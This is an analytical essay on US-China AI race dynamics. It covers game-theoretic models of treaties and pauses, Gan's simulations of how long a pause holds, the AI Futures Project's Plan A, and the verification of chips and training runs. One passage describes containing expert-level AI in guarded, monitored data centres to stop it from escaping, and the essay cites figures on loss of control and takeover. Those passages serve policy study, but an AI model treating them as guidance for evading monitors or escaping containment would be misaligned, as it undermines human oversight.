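The leader's choice depends just as much on the value of control. With a 40% risk and a 90% chance of winning, the leader refuses the equal split only if control is worth more than about 3.3 times as much as survival. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that control could be worth that much. He argues that advanced AI will enable neither a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one, so the winner of the race still could not safely invade its rival. If control is worth 1 instead of 4, racing gives the leader 1.14 and the equal split gives it 1.35. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that governments act on what they believe AI can do, so a leader that expected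 dominance would refuse even if Fearon was right.

The follower would gain from a treaty even if it got no share of control. Racing gives it 0.6 × (1 + 0.4) = 0.84, while such a treaty would be worth 0.9 because the follower would be more likely to survive. The leader needs about 52% of control to prefer the treaty to a race. Any division that gives the leader more than that leaves both countries better off, because a treaty raises their combined payoff from 3.6 to 5.4. A leader that turns down the equal split therefore has a reason to ask for better terms, but not to reject every treaty.

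### Who has more reason to reject a freeze

The follower may be harder to persuade to pause than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence, whereas a state that pauses takes full precautions. If both pause, the frontrunner keeps its higher chance of eventually winning, so a mutual pause preserves the follower's disadvantage.

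Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe from loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before each state would rather pause. For a winner-takes-all contest in which the stronger side usually wins and the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning, their formulas imply that the frontrunner will join a mutual pause however mild the catastrophe. The follower will join only if the catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once the catastrophe is about as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner will pause even if the follower races. When the catastrophe is between about 1 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the frontrunner pauses and the follower does not, which they call Subversion.

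The difference arises because a frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning can add at most ten percentage points by neglecting safety, while its rival has much more to gain. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model if one country starts ahead.

This undermines the strategic-lead argument as a case against a freeze, but only if the lead survives the pause. If the follower could catch up during the pause, the frontrunner's 90% would shrink and the pause would be closer to a common ceiling. The model also has only one round of choices. Roussel and colleagues note that a state could instead continue with more attention to safety, or keep building after its rival had won, but their model allows neither.

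### Relative gains

The leader in the worked example cares about its rival only because the two must share control. A government may also object to an agreement simply because the other side gains more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that a state must worry about its partner's gains because the partner may later become an enemy. In his formula, a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The value of k is higher when the partner is more threatening.

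In the worked example, a leader with a 70% chance of winning gains 0.42 by accepting the equal split instead of racing, but gives up an expected advantage of 0.96 over the follower. It should refuse if k is above 0.44. If the leader offers a freeze, a follower with a 10% chance of winning also gains 0.42, but the leader's advantage grows by 0.96, so the follower should refuse under the same condition. Concern for relative gains can therefore lead the leader to refuse an equal treaty and the follower to refuse a freeze. The freeze resembles the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject.

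Countries that care about relative gains can still reach a compromise. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and k is 1 for both countries, both prefer a treaty to a race as long as the leader gets between 68% and 85% of control. The range narrows as k rises, but it disappears only if the countries care about nothing except the gap between them. They would then have no common interest in avoiding the catastrophe, which is implausible for any government that expects to be harmed by it.

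Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concerns about relative gains block cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care intensely about the gap between them. The effect weakens quickly when there are more states or when they also care about their own payoffs. This is less reassuring for AI than for trade, since the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else in AI.

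Robert Powell asked why states would care about the gap. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he assumed that they care only about their own payoffs, but that a state pulling ahead may be able to use force. If the stronger state would lose little enough in a war to start one, its rival cannot risk letting it gain more, and cooperation fails. If war would do the stronger state too much harm, the two can cooperate. On this view, k depends on what the follower could do with its gains. Nuclear weapons would keep k low if Fearon is right about deterrence, but cyberattacks and economic coercion would raise it, because a government can use them without starting a war.

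### When a promise will not last

All these calculations assume that the two countries will keep their agreement. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell examined what happens when they cannot be sure of that. Two states may both prefer some settlement to a fight, but if one is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand more, and no higher authority will hold it to a promise not to. The declining state may then fight while it still has the advantage. Powell found that this happens when the shift in power is large and fast compared with what the two would save by avoiding a fight.

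A leader in AI could be in the same position. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning a race but signs a treaty that gives it 60% of control, which is worth 3.06 to it. The follower then catches up under the treaty until the leader would have only a 70% chance of winning if the agreement broke down. The leader would now accept as little as 38% of control to avoid a race. If the follower could push it down to that share, the treaty would be worth only 2.28 to the leader, less than the 2.76 it could have had by racing at the start. A leader that foresaw this would refuse the treaty, although both countries would have been better off under the original terms than in a race.

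The outcome depends heavily on how hard the follower can bargain. If the two countries divided the gains from a new deal evenly, the leader would get 3.18 after the shift in power and would have no reason to refuse.

The commitment problem can also make a leader more eager to sign, depending on what is shrinking its lead. A common ceiling lets the follower catch up, so signing exposes the leader to later demands. But if the follower is already catching up without a treaty, refusing exposes the leader to the same demands, and next year's terms will be worse than this year's. The leader should then seek a freeze while it is still well ahead and make the terms difficult to reopen. Removing chips or closing data centres would make them harder to reopen than a promise would, because rebuilding takes time. How much time is uncertain, and *Agreements Have a Clock* models how it shrinks as computing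 capacity grows during a pause.

When the lead is growing, the follower also faces a commitment problem. China may doubt that an American government would honour a deal once China could no longer threaten to race. Waiting for a bigger lead before negotiating, as Anthropic recommends, would strengthen that doubt.

### Paying a laggard not to compete

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines this doubt using a model of two states that build AI knowledge through research. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which brings lasting benefits to the state that makes it and lasting harm to the other. Research also occasionally causes failures that harm both states. The leader wants the laggard to stop its research and can offer money or knowledge in return.

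Paying the laggard to stop its research often fails. While the laggard is stopped, the gap grows until it can no longer compete, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and will start racing again before the payments end, so the leader will stop paying even earlier. If discoveries come quickly enough, this reasoning rules out the deal from the start. Paying everything in advance also fails, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research.

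Sharing knowledge can keep the laggard from racing in cases where paying it would not. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can still threaten to race if the leader stops sharing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, and both states suffer fewer failures.

Whether the two states agree to a deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. If ordinary advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard far enough behind will give up or accept a deal. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. If the advances are more valuable, the laggard will do research however far behind it is, and the leader will share only if it fears being overtaken. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, both states accept a deal when the leader is two discoveries ahead. The laggard prefers to race when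 the leader is only one ahead, and the leader prefers to race when it is three or more ahead. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a deal more likely. In the same calculation, when the penalty for losing was cut from 4 to 1, the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything, whatever the size of the gap. This complicates the idea that a larger lead makes cooperation more likely, because beyond some point the leader no longer needs to cooperate.

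A deal can hold without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager also model a laggard that can do research in secret. Some deals then fail, but others survive, for instance when transformative AI is probably far away or when failures would do serious damage. In those cases, the small chance of winning does not justify secret research.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected to a draft that simply banned them from acquiring any. The United States and the Soviet Union revised it to guarantee access to civilian nuclear technology, partly because several of those states could have built a bomb within a decade. Around 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them. But the evidence is mixed. Some of the research that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian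 help were more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a programme.

Unlike a slowdown treaty, this bargain lets the leader keep developing AI while the laggard stops. It would suit a government that trusted its own developers and worried about everyone else's. It would do nothing about accidents in the leader's laboratories, and it would require China to accept second place in exchange for American technology that Washington is currently trying to keep from it.

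### How much safety a lead can buy

The case for refusal assumes, among other things, that the leader can make itself safe without a treaty. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by neglecting safety. In this model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when there is more enmity between them, and when they know more about each other's capabilities.

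*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended this model to two states and added luck, so the stronger state does not always win. Each state starts with a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its technology works without disaster. Choosing full safety lowers a state's capability by one unit. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a state loses when its rival wins safely.

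When luck plays no part, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9 and a lead of 0.45, the leader takes half the possible precautions and the laggard takes 5%. The leader wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster. It cannot be more careful, because the laggard would overtake it by cutting corners. Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead rests on the same reasoning.

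A leader can therefore do without a treaty if its lead is large enough for it to take all the precautions it needs. It can also worry somewhat less if its rival is weak or not very hostile. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), such a rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Neither condition holds for a leader with a small lead over a capable and hostile rival.

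Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that the value of information depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. In a very decisive race between hostile states, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy, because states that learn they are close will take extreme risks to win. Openness is safer when the race is less decisive, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. Treaty inspections could therefore make a race more or less dangerous. This effect is separate from the trade-off between transparency and security that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have studied.

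The Cold War offers examples of both. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". American officials, who could not check the claim, believed they were behind and built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 showed publicly that the two countries were close in space technology, and it led Washington to speed up its programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

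The model includes no treaty, and its states cannot increase their capability over time. In an extension, both the winner and the loser can cause a disaster. Each state then has less control over the total risk and takes fewer precautions, which would make an agreement on safety more valuable.

### Whether a leader would pause first

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can grow and who can respond to each other. They think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

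In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. When both advance together, profits grow at α − β. The model summarises the danger of racing in a single figure, the effective hazard. Permanent pacing, in which both firms advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, can last if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Permanent racing can last if it is no higher than (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, between 0.5 and 1 they may either race or pace, and above 1 racing cannot last.

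Under the pacing strategy, the leader stops until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader does this without a treaty because it values the safer future more than its lead. But if safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would lose more by waiting than it would gain, so it races forever. In the middle range, the leader's choice also depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, slowing down against a rival that will race regardless earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The difference is small, but the leader has no reason to slow down unless it expects the follower to slow down too.

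Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when a model is deployed, a cheat can build a lead before anyone notices. In most of the middle range of effective hazard, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short. When the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because racing is too dangerous even for a cheat. A leader that cites hidden Chinese progress as its reason for refusing must therefore also believe that the danger is moderate.

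*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. In this 2025 model, the winner takes almost everything, and a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy AI despite a negative expected value. This may be because a country suffers from the catastrophe whoever causes it. If its rival is going to deploy anyway, a country that holds back gives up the prize and does little to reduce its own risk.

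The two results differ partly because of who controls the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk depends on the most capable system, so a leader can reduce it by pausing, until the follower catches up. A country level with its rival cannot reduce the risk by pausing on its own, so it needs an agreement that stops both.

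## How long a lead survives a pause: simulation and verification

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan simulates a generic leader and follower to calculate how many months the leader can pause alone before the follower catches up, and how many months a leader that has signed a treaty has to respond to a breakout. The results show how much a treaty could add to what the leader can do alone, and how long the treaty might last.

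### How a follower catches a leader that has stopped

In Gan's model, each month the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the gap. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks by *a* + δG₀ a month at first, then more slowly as diffusion adds less.

Let *u* be the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops, which is δG₀/*a*. The follower then needs ln(1 + *u*)/δ months to catch up. If it was keeping pace before the halt, the raw lead was G₀/(*a* + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

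(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing and rises with its reliance on copying.

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Copying therefore supplies about 80% of the follower's progress when the leader stops. Six months later the follower has closed just over four months of the gap, and it needs another six months to close the remaining two or so.

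Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The group put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The 80% is derived from those two estimates and is sensitive to them, and nobody has measured it directly. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lead implies that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%.

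A leader could also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, and in Gan's full simulation that takes less than 1% of the leader's compute. But the gap shrinks almost to nothing at that speed, so the leader would have hardly any time to react if the follower sped up.

### What a treaty adds to a pause by the leader alone

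The full simulation starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months throughout, and better models speed up research.

Gan defines a catastrophe as a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of control over it. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

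In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months at the start, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months. Most of the reduction from the leader's pause comes from moving compute from capability research to safety research. If the leader spends the year serving customers and does no safety research, the risk is still 71%.

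These figures partly support the view that the leader can look after its own safety. In the first year, a treaty improves on a unilateral pause by only two percentage points. But under a unilateral pause, the follower has caught up after 12 months. The leader pulls ahead again when it restarts, but it has no spare time if the restart goes badly. Under a mutual pause, the leader is still six months ahead.

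A mutual pause has a much larger advantage over a unilateral one after the first year, because a leader that stays paused alone past month 12 is overtaken, while two countries that have both stopped can stay paused. A mutual pause of 24 months reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7%, and one of 36 months reduces it to 2.3%. A treaty therefore adds a great deal if safety research needs more than a year, but little otherwise.

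The leader could try to pause alone for longer by using better security and rules against distillation to restrict what the follower can copy. Halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for about 15 months and lowers the risk to 18%. That is a substantial improvement, but the risk is still more than twice what it is under a two-year mutual pause.

Other domestic measures could backfire. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal regulation would cap each company's estimated risk. As an example, it suggests this could reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. But when Gan simulates a monthly risk cap with a follower that keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%, because the cap slows the leader late in the process, when models are most dangerous, and the follower's less careful programme catches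 up. The AI Futures Project would relax the cap if China sped up, which might limit the added risk. In the simulation, the risk is 41% if the leader instead slows down steadily, devoting 5% of its compute to capability research and 25% to safety throughout.

All these results assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by using its AI to intervene. If both programmes instead run to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race, 94% if the leader pauses for 12 months, and 79% even if both countries pause for 24 months. In the simulation, the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, so its own system is still very dangerous after the leader has finished.

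The assumption a government should use depends partly on why it values the lead. If it expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage, it presumably expects it can stop the follower's programme. If it expects only the ordinary benefits of leadership, it has to worry about what the follower builds later. It could reduce that risk by sharing safety research. When both programmes run to completion, the risk after a 12-month leader-only pause falls from 94% to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

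The case for a treaty is also stronger if AI develops more slowly than Gan's main scenario assumes. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the best unilateral pause leaves a 49% risk, compared with 26% for a 24-month mutual pause. These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger.

### Why the response window shrinks

A freeze holds the capability gap steady, but in Gan's model both countries keep installing chips. The longer the pause has lasted, the more compute a follower has when it breaks the pause, and the sooner it reaches the level where the leader stopped. The leader's response window is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart.

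Gan combines this with a game in which the two governments must agree on how much to spend on monitoring. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a successful breakout 3.2 to the country that cheats. A country caught in time falls back to the open race. If it has a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as restraint. Monitors therefore need only a 32% chance of catching a breakout within the response window. As the window shrinks, they have to work faster to keep that chance, which costs more.

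| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

Once the agreement is worth less than 1.0, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. That happens when the response window falls below 6.89 months, at month 18.9 of the pause. The visible gap between the two countries has not changed by then, so a government watching only that gap would miss the problem.

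Better terms postpone that date. If the treaty also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, cooperation is worth more and lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never reach an agreement.

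Cooperation ends much sooner if the leader is slow to respond to a breakout. If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If it first had to give the 12 months' notice that Scher and colleagues propose, it could not respond in time even to a breakout at the start of the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice, the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. In Gan's model, even that delay would limit cooperation to roughly the first four months. A treaty therefore needs a much faster procedure for responding to a proven violation than for ordinary withdrawal.

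The window is also shorter when the follower depends less on copying. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it can catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement then cannot start at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, but it can at half that cost. If a leader refuses a treaty now and hopes to negotiate later, its rival's growing stock of chips may therefore make a treaty harder to enforce by then.

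But a stronger leader can also make agreement harder. In Gan's main example, each country can expect half of the control at stake in a race. If the leader can expect 60%, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to cheat, and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

### How far to trust the dates

The AI Futures Project supplied the lead, the catch-up time, the 18-month development period and the 75% risk from unrestrained development. It chose the last two to illustrate a proposal for domestic regulation, and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Gan chose the rate of compute growth and all the values in the game. Survival is worth 1, control is worth 4, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% under mutual restraint, 20% if one country advances and 40% if both do. Gan says no evidence guides the values for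 survival and control. The monitoring cost is also an assumption.

Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long a real treaty would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it holds in every variation Gan tries that starts with a window. It follows from the assumption that a secret programme can use the country's growing compute.

The game assumes a 40% risk from a race, half of what the simulation gives. If Gan uses the simulated risks instead, the leader would rather stay paused than restart such a deadly race, so its threat to respond is empty and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4. If Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat works at once, but the agreement is worth so little that it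 fails almost immediately at the baseline monitoring cost. An agreement is easiest to sustain when governments think a race is dangerous but not too dangerous to resume.

Deterrence also falls short of what many governments would call security. With a 32% chance of detection, a follower that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for in the baseline case. A leader that distrusts its rival's judgment, and not just its intentions, might reasonably refuse such a treaty.

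On the other hand, the game may exaggerate what a successful breakout achieves, because it treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause passes the frozen leader, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The breakout does lasting harm only if the follower can exploit its temporary lead, for instance by launching a cyberattack.

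That reassurance depends on the follower being weak. Gan's calibration implies that the follower's own research achieves no more than the leader could with 1.7% of its compute. If Chinese companies are better at original research than that, a breakout would be faster and more likely to last.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes an agreement intended to last much longer than the one in Gan's example. The project calls the scenario's course of action Plan A because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

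Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* is the most complete short account of the plan, and its author wrote some of the scenario's text. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then find existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other. Companies still train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate.

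During the pause, AI systems as capable as top experts would work on alignment in guarded data centres, where humans and other AI systems would monitor them. The developers would not have to trust these systems completely, because the data centres would be secure enough to stop them from escaping. The authors would wait before building a superintelligence because they accept that these precautions would not contain one.

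Plan A combines a shared ceiling with public AI research, so it would largely eliminate the American lead. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason for China to accept, since China is currently losing and "an enforced tie" would be in its favour. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A treaty that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections cannot resolve that disagreement, because it concerns what each side would gain if everyone complied.

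Plan A's pause would also be hard to sustain on Gan's assumptions. The two countries would be close to equal by 2035, so a breakout would matter only if it opened a large enough lead. Even then, Gan's baseline agreement falls far short of five years. It lasts until month 12.4 if the cheating country needs a lead of 12 months of full-speed progress, and until month 22.8 if it needs to complete all 18 months of development.

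Ending a pause carries a further danger. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines how restarting with more chips lets a developer catch up after a pause. In one calculation, a pause that begins after month 12.8 of an 18-month takeoff increases the risk. Plan A proposes responding to a collapse with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side places its newest computers where the other could destroy them.

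Plan A differs from Gan's example in one way that favours a longer agreement. A cheating government in Gan's model can use its whole national programme, including all the chips it has added during the pause. Under Plan A, it would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find.

### Counting the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that the big clusters and data centres where large-scale AI development takes place are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A treaty would probably begin with each party declaring its chips and where it keeps them. Inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records and then track every new chip from the factory.

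In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, whereas developers are learning to spread a training run across many smaller sites. Chip declarations would still miss chips that had left official channels before the treaty began. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute.

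Plan A estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, using customer records from manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Outsiders' tracing is much less complete so far. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. Governments should do better because they would have company records, intelligence services and the power to compel answers. It is much less certain that they could reach 98.5% in a country whose government was trying to hide chips.

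Smuggled chips from 2025 would matter less over time if no new ones leaked. Plan A's scenario of a covert Chinese project assumes a hidden stock equivalent to about 500,000 H100s in early 2029, when the world has the equivalent of about 200 million. The 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled would be about 0.3% of that total. Controlling new production is therefore more important than finding every old chip.

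### Inspecting data centres and training runs

Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any chips. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. A less intrusive method would verify each chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world. Each chip would need a secret cryptographic key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

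Neither method finds undeclared sites. Power supplies and satellite images can reveal large facilities, and cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that the search becomes intractable as facilities get smaller, because small ones look more like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check. A treaty could lower the size threshold for suspicious clusters, but inspectors would then find it harder to detect every cluster above it.

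Once inspectors have located the chips, they still have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a record of all its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. If the record accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little remains for a prohibited training run. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still answer users' questions but many groups can't train a large model together.

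These audits could miss a run that a developer had split into small pieces or disguised as permitted work. Repeating a job may also reveal the owner's code or users' data, which is the problem McBride and Thierer raised. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the checks in a data centre that both sides trust, though they acknowledge that this would be hard to arrange. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would not need chips that both sides trust. Devices on the network would record what goes in and out, and inspectors would examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection.

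Algorithms are harder to monitor than any of this. A few researchers can develop a more efficient training method without using many chips, and a government could then do more with the chips it has hidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible checks on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations. Scher and colleagues would use interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their research ban. These could uncover a large conspiracy but are less likely to uncover a small, loyal team.

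Much of the verification technology is not ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought most of the methods they studied would take years of research and development, although physical access could often substitute for them. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment in Plan A would take one to two years. The leading country can do this work without slowing down or committing to a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

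### What hidden chips could achieve

Gan's simpler formula gives a rough idea of how much inspections would help. The table applies it to the follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying. It shows how long a secret programme would need to catch a leader that had stopped, if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, and the number of hidden chips does not grow.

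| Share of the follower's compute in the secret programme | Catch-up time if it can keep copying | Catch-up time if copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12 months | 29 months |
| One third | 15 months | 51 months |
| 1.5% | 26 months | 20 years |

Confining the follower to 1.5% of its compute more than doubles the leader's response window, even if copying continues. But if the follower hides a third of its compute and keeps using it, it is delayed by only three months, because most of its early progress comes from copying. A third is the share that Epoch AI estimates smugglers supplied. Inspections alone would therefore not be enough. The leader would also need to protect its existing models and methods, which conflicts with Plan A's proposal to make research public.

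Plan A calculates that a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a harder goal than catching a frozen leader. A passage quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives a covert project in this scenario a less than 10% chance of success. Plan A concludes that China would have no reason to try.

The commenter disagrees, arguing that China might value slowing America down for its own sake. China could then sign, run a secret project and benefit even if the project failed. But the treaty would slow China's declared programme too, and a failed secret project would add nothing to what China had gained by signing. Under Plan A, that gain is the chance to catch up, which China would get by complying. For a leader in that position, what it would lose under the ceiling is a stronger reason to refuse than the fear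 of cheating.

Cheating would become a bigger concern as the technology improved. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous model, two governments that distrust each other can no longer verify an agreement, because either could hide a few such machines. Plan A is meant to finish its work before then, and it would limit algorithmic progress to gain time. A leading country considering a treaty therefore has to judge both how many chips its rival could hide today and how quickly the necessary hardware will shrink.

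## How large the American lead is and what it consists of

Most of the calculations so far assume an American lead of six or seven months, a figure that comes from comparing models' test scores. Other estimates range from almost nothing to several years, mainly because they measure different things.

### From test scores to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score for each model. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and works out how long ago the best American model last scored no higher than that, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4. Finke's seven-month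 figure comes from Epoch AI.

On 1 December 2025, the highest Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 when it came out on 16 April, so the gap was seven and a half months. But the margin of error on the Chinese score ran from 139.8 to 153.2, so a few more test results could have put the Chinese model ahead of o3 and cut the gap sharply.

A later test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had a similar result. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty, and uses the difference between them to calculate the model's chance of success.

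DeepSeek's own results put the same model only two months behind. The model did well on widely used public tests, scoring 90% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. It scored 46% on a partly secret set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5, and 44% on an unpublished software test, compared with 78%. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models. But CAISI is part of the American government, and outsiders cannot check its unpublished test.

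### The gap at the end of 2026

More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing the two countries, because most leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. Its newer method counts an open model as level unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months. The four-month figure therefore does not mean that China had gained three months since the earlier estimate. An earlier Epoch AI study of open-weight models had put their lag at three months for 2023 to 2025, so the gap may have grown slightly.

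*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight model by how long ago a closed model first matched its score. The latest figure is smaller: on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so launch-day figures understate the usual lag. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind, so the United States leads only because of its closed models.

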